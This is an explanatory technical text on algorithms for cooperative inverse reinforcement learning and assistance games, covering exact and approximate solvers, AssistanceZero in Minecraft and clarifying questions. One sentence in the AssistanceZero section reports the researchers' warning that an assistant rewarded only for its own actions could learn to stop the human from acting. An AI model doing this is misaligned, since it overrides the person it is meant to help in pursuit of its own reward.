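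Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that every CIRL game has a corresponding single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and that for every policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same discounted reward. A kitchen with 50 possible states and two dishes therefore gives 100 hidden states, however many steps the game lasts. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state must also include each agent's history of observations. With two possible observations per step, an agent can have 1,024 histories after ten steps.

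A POMDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the planner's belief, and here the planner already sees the state of the world. Some optimal policy pair therefore needs only the current state and the machine's belief, as mentioned earlier. The human chooses her action by looking up her own goal in the decision rule for that state and belief.

The reduction depends on the machine having no private information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the human and the machine can each make private observations repeatedly. These games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so they are as hard to solve as the general problem.

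### Too many decision rules

The hidden states in the reduced problem are manageable, but the actions are not. A decision rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each of |Θ| goals, and the coordinator combines it with one of |Aᴿ| machine actions. The number of actions is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|.

If each player has three actions, there are 3⁴ × 3 = 243 coordinator actions with four goals and 177,147 with ten. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so even a single decision rule is too large to write down as a table.

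Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem can still be very hard to solve because its action space is larger. A standard solver considers every action at every step, which can offset much of the reduction's benefit.

### Fixing the machine's plan first

Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the decision rules by using the fact that the human knows both the state and the goal.

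If a planner chooses the decision rule first, it has to judge the table as a whole, because the entries affect one another. Whether tomatoes are a good signal for soup depends on what the human would add for a sandwich, because both entries determine what the machine should believe after seeing tomatoes.

Malik and colleagues start with the machine's conditional plan instead. The plan is σ = (aᴿ, v), where aᴿ is the machine's action now and v(aᴴ) is the plan it will follow after seeing the human take aᴴ. Fixing the plan fixes the machine's reply to each human action, so what the human would have done under another goal no longer affects her reward under the true one.

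Let α_σ(s, θ) be the expected reward from following plan σ in state s if the goal is θ. The list of these values for all states and goals is the plan's *α-vector*. If the human takes action aᴴ now, her expected reward is

Q_σ(s, θ, aᴴ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ given s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ).

The last factor is the value of the plan v(aᴴ) in the next state. If the human follows decision rule δ, the average reward under belief *b* is Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_σ(s, θ, δ(θ)). Each entry of δ appears in only one term of this sum, so the planner can choose each entry separately:

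max_δ Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_σ(s, θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) · max_aᴴ Q_σ(s, θ, aᴴ).

With three human actions and ten goals, the left side compares 59,049 decision rules. The right side needs only 30 values of Q. It also gives the new rule for calculating a plan's value:

α_σ(s, θ) = max_aᴴ Q_σ(s, θ, aᴴ).

This is the *modified Bellman update*. A Bellman update calculates the value of acting now from the values of acting later. Malik and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the state, so they put the immediate reward outside the maximum.

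The update preserves optimality because the best combination of a decision rule and a plan is the same whichever the planner chooses first. Malik and colleagues note in their proof that the human knows θ, so she can calculate the value of each of her actions from the α-vectors. Taking the maximum always keeps her best action, so the update never discards the optimal policy pair. If she were unsure of the state or the goal, she would have to choose one action for several hidden states, and the terms could no longer be maximized separately.

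Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same step in a one-round game. They pair each machine policy with the human's best response, then search only over machine policies.

### A game with two goals

A small example shows that both orders of calculation give the same answer. The human acts first and chooses *x*, for a reward of 1, or *y*, for a reward of 0. The machine sees her choice and then takes action A or B. Action A gives a reward of 3 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, and B gives the reverse. The two goals are equally likely, and there is no discounting.

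A planner who starts with the human's decision rule has four rules to consider. If the human takes the same action under both goals, the machine learns nothing about the goal and earns 1.5 on average. If the human takes a different action under each goal, the machine learns the goal and earns 3.

| Action under goal 1 | Action under goal 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
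| x | y | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
| y | x | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 |
| y | y | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |

A planner who uses the modified update starts with the machine's plan. Suppose that plan is "A after *x*, B after *y*". Under goal 1, *x* earns 1 + 3 = 4 and *y* earns 0, so the human takes *x* and the plan is worth 4. Under goal 2, *x* earns 1 and *y* earns 0 + 3 = 3, so she takes *y* and the plan is worth 3. The plan's average value is 3.5. The same calculation gives the values of the other three plans.

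| Machine's plan | Value under goal 1 | Value under goal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after x, B after y | 4 (she takes x) | 3 (she takes y) | 3.5 |
| B after x, A after y | 3 (she takes y) | 4 (she takes x) | 3.5 |
| A after either | 4 (she takes x) | 1 (she takes x) | 2.5 |
| B after either | 1 (she takes x) | 4 (she takes x) | 2.5 |

In the first plan, the human gives up a reward of 1 under goal 2 so that the machine can earn 3. A human who ignored the machine would always take *x*, and the pair would earn only 2.5. If the reward for *x* were more than 3, signalling with *y* would no longer be worthwhile.

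The planner can discard two of the four plans regardless of how likely each goal is. "A after either" is no better than "A after *x*, B after *y*" under goal 1 and is worse under goal 2. Likewise, "B after either" is no better than "B after *x*, A after *y*" under one goal and is worse under the other. If goal 1 has probability *p*, "A after *x*, B after *y*" is worth 3 + *p* and "B after *x*, A after *y*" is worth 4 − *p*. At *p* = 0.7, they are worth 3.7 and 3.3, while a human who always takes *x* gets 3.1. The better plan uses the action that earns a reward to signal the more likely goal.

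At even odds, the two plans tie. Which one a solver returns depends on how it breaks ties, and both players have to use the same one. If the human follows the first and the machine follows the second, she takes *x* under goal 1 and the machine replies with B, for a total of 1. Under goal 2, she takes *y* and the machine replies with A, for a total of 0. The average is 0.5, much less than the 2.5 they would earn if the machine ignored her. An earlier paper, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), also solves CIRL games by working backwards and describes the same problem, in which two human actions can have two possible interpretations and each can be self-consistent.

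The example also shows how a popular shortcut can fail. The analyst fixes one player's policy, finds the other's best response, and repeats until neither policy changes. Suppose the human always takes *x* and the machine always replies with A. Neither can do better by changing alone, so the procedure stops at a plan worth 2.5 and misses the plans worth 3.5. Nayyar and colleagues warn that such procedures do not, in general, find the best pair of policies. The modified update avoids this problem because it calculates the human's best response to every plan, including plans that respond to a signal she is not yet sending.

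### The algorithm

For a game with many steps, Malik and colleagues adapt *value iteration*, a standard method that starts at the end of the game and works backwards:

1. Begin with the trivial plans at the end of the game, when nobody has anything left to do.
2. Go back one step. Form every plan that consists of a machine action and, for each human action, one of the later plans that remain.
3. For each new plan, state and goal, calculate the value Q of each human action.
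4. Take the largest of these values as the plan's value for that state and goal.
5. Discard plans that are not the best at any belief.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the start of the game. Then choose the plan with the highest average value under the machine's initial belief.

The solver never lists the human's decision rules, but the analyst can recover them by noting which action gave the maximum in step 4.

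### A human who makes mistakes

The algorithm can also handle a noisily rational human. In step 4, the solver replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by the probability that she takes each one:

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ_aᴴ π(aᴴ given Q_σ) · Q_σ(s, θ, aᴴ).

Her choice probabilities π may follow the Boltzmann model or any other rule based on the values Q. The update in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* already included a model of human decision making, but Malik and colleagues note that it only allowed the Boltzmann form.

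In the two-goal game with β = 1, the plan "A after x, B after y" is worth about 3.34 instead of 3.5. Under goal 1, the human takes the right action 98 per cent of the time, since it earns 4 more than the alternative. Under goal 2, it earns only 2 more, so she takes it 88 per cent of the time. The value of the plan "A after either" falls from 2.5 to 2.23, so the first plan is still better and the machine should still treat her action as a signal.

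Malik and colleagues present the noisy version as a way to find the machine's optimal policy for an imperfect human. However, their optimality proof assumes that the human always takes her best action, and the result can fail when she does not. The earlier example of the good and the poor route is a counterexample. A Boltzmann human with β = 0.5 earns about 9.93 on average if the machine never helps on the poor route, and about 9.62 if it does.

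The algorithm nevertheless chooses the plan that helps. It works backwards, so it compares the later plans first. Helping is better on the poor route and makes no difference on the good one, so the algorithm discards the plan that does not help before calculating how that plan would affect her choice of route. This does no harm if the human is perfectly rational, because she takes the good route either way.

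### How much time the update saved in 2018

Malik and colleagues tested the update on kitchen games with two ingredients. Each player could add either ingredient or do nothing, so each had three actions. They compared ordinary exact value iteration on the reduced POMDP with the modified version. The action counts in the table follow from the formula for the reduced problem.

| Recipes | Actions in the reduced POMDP | Standard update | Modified update |
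|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The computer had 16 gigabytes of memory. The times are dated, but how they grew with the number of recipes still matters. Adding a third recipe made the standard solver almost 90 times slower and the modified solver only about 1.6 times slower. With three recipes, the modified solver was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one.

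This gain is larger than the theory guarantees. Malik and colleagues prove that the update reduces the time and memory needed for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, which is 9 for two recipes and 27 for three. They assume that the work grows in proportion to the number of actions. In practice, a solver must also compare plans before discarding any, and that work can grow faster than the number of plans, which probably explains some of the difference.

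The test covered only small games and compared the new method with one exact solver. It shows that decision rules were a serious bottleneck for that solver, but not how the method compares with exact solvers designed for Dec-POMDPs.

### What remains exponential

The modified update removes the exponential dependence on the number of goals, but the machine still has a huge number of conditional plans. If N plans remain for the later steps, adding one step at the start produces

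|Aᴿ| · N^|Aᴴ|

new plans, because the machine can follow any of the N plans after each human action. With three actions for each player, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two steps and about 1.6 million for three, if the solver discards none. Discarding plans often helps a great deal, as it did in the two-goal game, but there is no guarantee that it will.

The number of human actions appears in the exponent, so extra actions increase the computation more than extra goals do. The 2018 tests showed this too. With three ingredients, the standard solver did not finish within two hours, and the modified solver took five seconds, up from a fraction of a second with two. For larger games, Malik and colleagues used the update in approximate solvers that sample beliefs or possible futures.

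A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the remaining difficulty in every case. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this for a game with one round and a known probability for each goal. Suppose the human's action affects the reward only as a signal, she has *k* signals, and each machine action satisfies some of the possible goals. The machine can prepare one action for each signal. If all goals are equally likely, the best plan therefore uses the *k* actions that together satisfy the most goals. This is the *maximum coverage* problem. With 100 machine actions and 10 signals, there are about 17 trillion sets of actions to choose from. Finding a policy pair that is guaranteed to earn more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 per cent, is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every such game unless P = NP.

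Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider the modified update too slow for a robot that has to plan while it works, but they identify a class of games that are easier to solve because the human's next action can reveal her goal completely. The planner then has to handle uncertainty for only one step. After that, the human and the robot both know the goal, so the planner can calculate the value of the rest of the game by solving an ordinary Markov decision process for each goal.

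This shortcut is exact only if both players can work out, without consulting each other, which action stands for which goal. There must also be enough actions for each goal to have its own. In the kitchen with two ingredients and six recipes, the human has only three actions, so a single action cannot identify every recipe.

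## Computing a plan when the problem is too large to solve exactly

When even the modified Bellman update leaves too many conditional plans to store, the analyst must settle for an approximate plan. The choice of method depends on the size of the game, and the guarantees get weaker as the game gets larger. In a fairly small game, a solver can plan for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. In a larger one, it can plan from the current situation alone by simulating possible futures. If there are too many goals to list, a neural network can estimate the belief, and a learned model can stand in for the human.

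### Planning for a sample of beliefs

A *belief point* is a single belief, such as 0.7 for the sandwich and 0.3 for soup. Exact value iteration keeps every plan that is best at some belief. *Point-based value iteration* (PBVI) chooses a finite set of belief points and keeps only the best plan at each. With 50 belief points, PBVI keeps at most 50 plans at each step, no matter how long the game is.

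This can lose value in the two-goal game from the previous section, where the two signalling plans are worth 3 + *p* and 4 − *p* if goal 1 has probability *p*. A solver whose only belief point is *p* = 0.8 keeps the first plan and discards the second. If the machine's belief is instead *p* = 0.1, the first plan is worth 3.1 and the discarded one 3.9. With a second belief point at *p* = 0.2, the solver would have kept both plans and avoided the loss.

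A *backup* is a Bellman update at one belief point. In ordinary PBVI, the backup uses fixed observation probabilities. In an assistance game, the observation is the human's action, so Malik and colleagues first calculate her values Q, as in the exact method. The solver uses these values to calculate how likely she is to take each action under each goal, and replaces the fixed probabilities with the results. It then averages each plan's value over the goals, weighted by their probabilities at the belief point, and keeps the plan with the highest average. To add belief points, it simulates one step from each existing point and keeps the new belief farthest from the set.

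Malik and colleagues prove that the error in the calculated value is at most

(R_max − R_min)ε / (1 − γ)².

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. ε is the largest distance from any belief the machine can reach to the nearest belief point.

Suppose there are two goals, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. If the belief points are *p* = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the belief farthest from any point differs from its nearest point by 0.05 in each probability, so ε = 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, which is no help because a reward of 1 at every step forever is also worth 10. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires ε = 0.001, or 1,001 evenly spaced points. With ten goals, a grid with the same spacing would have about 3 × 10²¹ points.

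The bound still shows how the error scales. Halving ε halves the bound, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100. However, it describes the worst case, and solvers can do much better in practice. Malik and colleagues gave standard PBVI and their adapted version an hour each on the kitchen game. Both found the maximum value of 0.9025 with three or four ingredients. With five, the standard version found a plan worth 0. The adapted version reached the maximum with five, six and seven. In a test with four recipes, the adapted version reached 0.679 and the standard one 0.451.

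### Searching from the current situation

A machine in the middle of a task only needs a good action for its current belief. *Monte Carlo tree search* looks for one by simulating many possible continuations and recording how well each went. POMCP, the version for POMDPs, builds a tree that branches on possible actions and observations, and its estimates improve as it runs more simulations.

Malik and colleagues adapted POMCP to the CIRL game by keeping separate estimates of the human's values for each goal. One simulation in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9 and invented estimates, goes as follows:

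1. **Sample a goal.** The solver draws a dish from the machine's current belief. Suppose it draws soup.
2. **Choose the machine's action.** The solver picks the action with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Suppose it picks meat.
3. **Choose the human's action.** The solver looks up her estimated values for soup, again with a bonus for seldom-tried actions. Suppose tomatoes have averaged 0.60 over four earlier simulations, and she picks them.
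4. **Continue down the tree.** The solver updates the counter and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. From there, both players act at random. Suppose they happen to finish the soup at the second step, which is worth 0.81.
5. **Back up the result.** The human's estimate for tomatoes under soup becomes (4 × 0.60 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.64. The machine's estimate for meat covers all goals. If it averaged 0.50 over 20 simulations, it becomes 0.51. The human's estimates for the sandwich do not change.

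The human needs separate estimates because she knows which dish she wants. The machine has a single estimate for each action because it has to choose without knowing the dish.

Adapting POMCP also makes the search tree much narrower. With four ingredients and four recipes, each player has five actions, including doing nothing. Standard POMCP has to choose among 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 combinations of a decision rule and a machine action. With 30,000 simulations, it would try each combination fewer than ten times on average at the first step. The adapted version chooses among five machine actions and then five human actions.

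In the 2018 test with four recipes and 30,000 samples, the adapted version averaged 0.631 ± 0.221 and standard POMCP averaged 0.429 ± 0.183. FV-POMCP, a search method for teams whose members can all see each other's actions, averaged 0.511 ± 0.124. These ranges overlap a good deal, so this result alone is modest evidence. The result is clearer in the larger kitchens, with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, where only the adapted version solved the game within 30,000 samples.

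Malik and colleagues prove that the adapted search converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows without limit. After any finite number, the machine can be too sure of the wrong goal. POMCP represents the belief at each point in the tree by the goals of the simulations that passed through it. Suppose 200 simulations passed through the history the real players have reached, and the correct probability of soup there is 0.01. There is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 200 had soup as the goal. The machine will then treat soup as impossible, and nothing the human does can change that unless the solver adds new samples. This is more likely if the solver assumes the human is more rational than she is, because a simulated human who wants soup will then almost never make the mistake the real one just made.

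### More goals than a program can list

The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so even a large sample of houses would almost certainly leave out the right one. The human and the assistant build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a small subset is valid. Only the human sees the plan of the house. Both players receive 1 for a correct placement or break and −1 for an incorrect one. The houses come from a dataset of structures that people built in an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistants on houses not used in training.

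The first attempt used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead, but it barely helped. If the assistant thinks a cell has a 0.4 probability of needing wood and a 0.6 probability of needing to stay empty, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Most placements early in training also have negative expected reward, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing before it learns to predict the house. The human's actions also affect the shared reward, which makes it harder to tell whether the assistant's own actions helped.

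PPO did somewhat better when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. But they warn that an assistant rewarded this way is no longer solving the assistance game. It could learn to stop the human from acting so that it can take the actions itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal and to choose actions as separate tasks. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can look up the result of any move in the rules of the game. An assistant can't, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a goal it cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with four outputs:

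| Output | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which assistant actions are promising | The actions that the search favoured |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The rewards that followed |
| Goal | The probability of each block type in each cell | The true house, which is available in training |
| Human action | What the human will do next | What the simulated human did |

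The goal output is 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, which is far more manageable than a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. It predicts each cell separately, so it can't represent the belief that two walls are either both stone or both wood. This limitation doesn't affect the expected reward of placing a block now, which depends only on the cell where the block goes.

In each simulation, the search picks an assistant action using the action's estimated value, the policy output and the number of times it has tried that action. It then samples a human action from the network's prediction and calculates the next state. To estimate the reward, it averages over the predicted goals. For the human's part of the reward, it uses the goal prediction made after her action, because placing a block is evidence that the house needs one there. When the search reaches a new history, it uses the network's value estimate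 instead of simulating random moves, and backs up the result. During training, AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations for each move in 256 parallel games and used the results to improve the network.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 episodes with a simulated human that had learned to imitate real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
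|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose actions directly from the policy output, without search during the test. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from how it was trained, not from extra computation at test time.

The network can also settle on a goal too early. Laidlaw and colleagues found that its goal predictions tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. They added a penalty for predictions that moved too far from those the network had made when the training data was collected. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent in a smaller test, although the margins of error, about 5 points each, overlap. Without a memory of earlier steps, the assistant's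 net contribution was slightly below zero.

### A best response to a learned human

AssistanceZero's results depend on the simulated human it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO version approximates the Boltzmann model. Three used *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict what people did. The recordings covered 18 episodes by five people, who played half of the episodes alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. The last three used piKL, which combines behaviour cloning with tree search so that the simulated human pursues the goal but tends to act as people do.

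The table gives the results for both reward-based models and for the two imitation-based models that used all the recordings. The prediction error is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the action a person took.

| Simulated human | Prediction error, people building alone | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
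| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, picking at random from 20,000 actions would give an error of 9.9. The PPO model therefore predicts people's actions worse than random guessing, because it is confident about actions they do not take. Behaviour cloning predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up over an episode, so it builds too slowly. The piKL model predicts actions almost as well and builds at close to human speed.

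Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-based models did worst. For their remaining experiments, the researchers used the piKL model trained on all the recordings.

Fixing the human model makes the game tractable, but the assistant is then only an approximate best response to that model, with no bound on the error, rather than half of an optimal policy pair. Training can miss better pairs that require the human to change too, as alternating best responses did in the two-goal game. The piKL human also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so she has no reason to choose an action to inform the assistant, and does so only if the people in the recordings did.

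In return, the assistant learns to interpret the way people already act. The human does not need to have calculated the same equilibrium, so the two avoid the mismatched conventions of the paperclips game. How well this works depends on how closely the recorded players behave like the people who will use the assistant.

### Testing the assistant with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One learned to predict the next human action from 10,000 simulated episodes in which the goal was hidden. The other started from that model and learned to imitate the expert assistant in the recordings. With the piKL human, these assistants reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. The imitation assistant had only nine recorded expert episodes to imitate,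 so the comparison does not show how it would do with plenty of data.

In a study that followed, 16 people each built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The game showed them the house to build, and they did not know which assistant they had.

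Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 ± 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions to build with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

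The study shows that an assistant trained with a simulated human can help real people. But it was small, and every participant had a complete and fixed plan to follow, so it provides little evidence about people who are still deciding what they want.

A solver can also perform very well in simulation but badly with a different human. Malik and colleagues trained a robot in the kitchen game, with three ingredients and four recipes, to work with a perfectly rational human who chose her ingredients partly to inform the robot. They then paired this robot with other simulated humans, and also tested robots trained for each of those humans.

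| Actual human | Success of the original robot | Success of a robot trained for this human |
|---|---|---|
| Informs the robot, perfectly rational | 100% | 100% |
| Informs the robot, noisily rational | 96% | 97% |
| Acts as if alone, perfectly rational | 74% | 70% |
| Acts as if alone, noisily rational | 36% | 48% |

Testing only the first pairing would have shown perfect success. The last column helps identify two causes of failure in the other pairings, neither of which better planning could fix. When the human acts as if alone and makes no mistakes, a robot with the right model of her does no better than the original one, so the problem is that the robot can learn too little from her actions. When she also makes mistakes, the right model raises success from 36 to 48 per cent, so part of the loss comes from the original robot's wrong assumptions about her.

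### Goals in plain language

When people describe their goals in their own words and may add to them as they go, nobody can list the goals beforehand, so standard POMDP solvers do not apply. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) calls this an *open-universe assistance game*. In its shopping example, the assistant keeps a probability distribution over goals inferred from the conversation, and either asks a question or adds items to the cart. It drops each goal from the distribution once the cart satisfies it.

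*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an approximate solver for games played in conversation. A language model generates a few things the user might mean, and the solver weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The solver then estimates a question's value of information by simulating the user's possible answers, and asks the question only if that value is greater than the cost to the user.

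An assistant has less reason to ask a clarifying question if the user can correct its answer afterwards. Suppose the assistant gives one reading of a request a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, a right answer is worth 1, and a question or a correction reduces that value by 0.1. If the assistant's first answer is final, answering now is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so it should answer without asking. In a test with ambiguous questions and the language model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR was the only method that reduced requests for clarification when users could make corrections.

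Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can fail to ask when one question wouldn't help but two would. Suppose a cook wants one of four equally likely dishes, and two yes-or-no questions would identify it. The right dish is worth 1, a safe dish is worth 0.6 whatever she wants, and each question subtracts 0.05. After one answer, the best guess is right only half the time, so the assistant would still serve the safe dish and end up 0.05 worse off than if it hadn't asked. REVOIR therefore never asks, although asking both questions would yield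 0.9.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their solver with a different user model from the one inside it, which is stricter than using the same model for both. But both user models were language models, and the solver has not yet been tested with real users. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

A stronger language model does not necessarily make a more realistic simulated user. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a user model built from a 1-billion-parameter assistant predicted text better than one built from an 8-billion-parameter assistant, with perplexities of 18.45 and 27.25 respectively (lower is better). *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may encounter only a narrow range of the conversations people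 have, and may fail with real users.

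## Reaching a joint plan without agreeing on it beforehand

A solver can compute an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the machine, but a designer can install only the machine's. The human chooses her own policy, and it may not match. Researchers have studied three ways to address this problem. The machine can reason about how the human would reason about it, the two can learn to coordinate over many rounds, or the machine can announce its policy and let her respond.

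### Alternating best responses

The simplest form of mutual reasoning starts with a guess about how the human behaves, such as an expert who acts as if alone, and then computes each party's best response to the other in turn. This shortcut got stuck in the earlier two-goal game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it *iterated best response* and mention it as an approximate method for CIRL games.

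Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a short proof that no step lowers the common reward. Let U(H, R) be the reward of a policy pair. H₀ is the initial human policy and R₀ is the best response to it. H₁ is any human policy that does at least as well against R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the best response to H₁. Then

U(H₀, R₀) ≤ U(H₁, R₀) ≤ U(H₁, R₁).

The first inequality holds because H₁ is no worse than H₀ against the same machine, and the second because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The human doesn't have to find her best policy, as long as she never switches to a worse one. If each player has finitely many policies and switches only for a higher reward, the procedure must stop. If both players also always choose best responses, it stops at an equilibrium.

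The equilibrium can be poor, as in the block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.3 to shape A.

As described earlier, a robot that holds this belief and expects an expert completes shape B whichever block the human adds. Whatever she does, the human therefore gets 0 if she wants A and 2 if she wants B. She has no reason to change her policy, so the procedure stops at an average reward of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If she used the side block only for A and the top block only for B, the pair could earn 2.

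### One round of mutual reasoning

Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis from April, claims that a robot that watches passively faces a hard limit on what it can infer, however rational the human is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the limit for two goals. Suppose a person working alone has *k* equally good actions under her true goal, and all of them are also among her *m* best actions under the other goal. If the robot's initial belief in the true goal is *b*, then as her assumed rationality grows, its belief after one of these actions approaches

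m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

In the block game, *k* = 1 and *m* = 2, so an initial belief of 0.3 rises to at most 0.46. This limit arises only when the goals share a best action, and it applies to a single observation. A second, equally ambiguous move would raise the belief to 0.63, but the shape is finished by then.

To get past this limit, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot simulate a short chain of reasoning. The numbers below follow from their formulas with β = 1 for the robot in step 2:

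1. **An expert acts as if alone.** She adds a side block for A, and either block for B.
2. **A robot learns from the expert.** It usually picks the better reply, but not always. After a side block it adds another side block 46 per cent of the time, and after a top block it adds another top block 12 per cent of the time.
3. **A human anticipates that robot.** If she wants A, a side block earns her 0.92 on average and a top block −0.24. If she wants B, a side block earns 1.08 and a top block 1.76. She therefore uses the side block for A and the top block for B.
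4. **The real robot anticipates that human.** It takes a side block to mean A and a top block to mean B, and the pair earns 2 under either goal.

The robot's occasional errors in step 2 are essential, because if it always picked the better reply, the human in step 3 would face the same ties as before and have no reason to signal. But the preference these errors create can be very weak. If the initial belief in A is 0.01 instead of 0.3, a human who wants B gains only 0.017 by choosing the top block. After seeing a side block, the robot in step 4 then considers A more likely only if it assumes her β is above about 270. With an initial belief of 0.3, a β of about 1 is enough.

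Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair if the game is *action-separable*, meaning that the human in step 3 has different best actions for different goals, and that none of these actions lowers the reward the pair could earn if the robot knew the goal. The policy pair is optimal because the human's first action reveals her goal and the pair then earns as much as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any pair can earn. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|, once the values for known goals are available.

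The earlier two-goal game, in which *x* earns 1 and *y* earns 0, fails the test. An expert takes *x* under both goals, so the robot in step 2 learns nothing from her choice, and the human in step 3 also takes *x*. One round of reasoning does not find the optimal pair, in which the human gives up a reward of 1 to send a signal.

The method has been tested only in calculations on the block game, without human participants. The game is also an easy test, because the final robot adds a side block whatever the human does. A robot that made the one move both shapes need, and left the other move to the human, would do just as well without inferring anything.

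### When the human reasons less than the machine assumes

Milli and Dragan's argument also implies that the more sophisticated R₁ can do no better than R₀ with a human who still follows H₀, because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The block game shows how much a robot can lose by expecting signals from a human who acts as if alone.

| Initial belief in A | Robot expects an expert, human is one | Robot expects signals, human signals | Robot expects signals, human is an expert |
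|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.01 |

The robot risks 0.1 for a possible gain of 0.6 when its belief is 0.3, but almost 1 for a possible gain of 0.02 when its belief is 0.01. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more readily to the human's actions even if its model of her is wrong, which gives her more control over the result. In the block game, she has an action that produces each shape, but she benefits only if she uses it.

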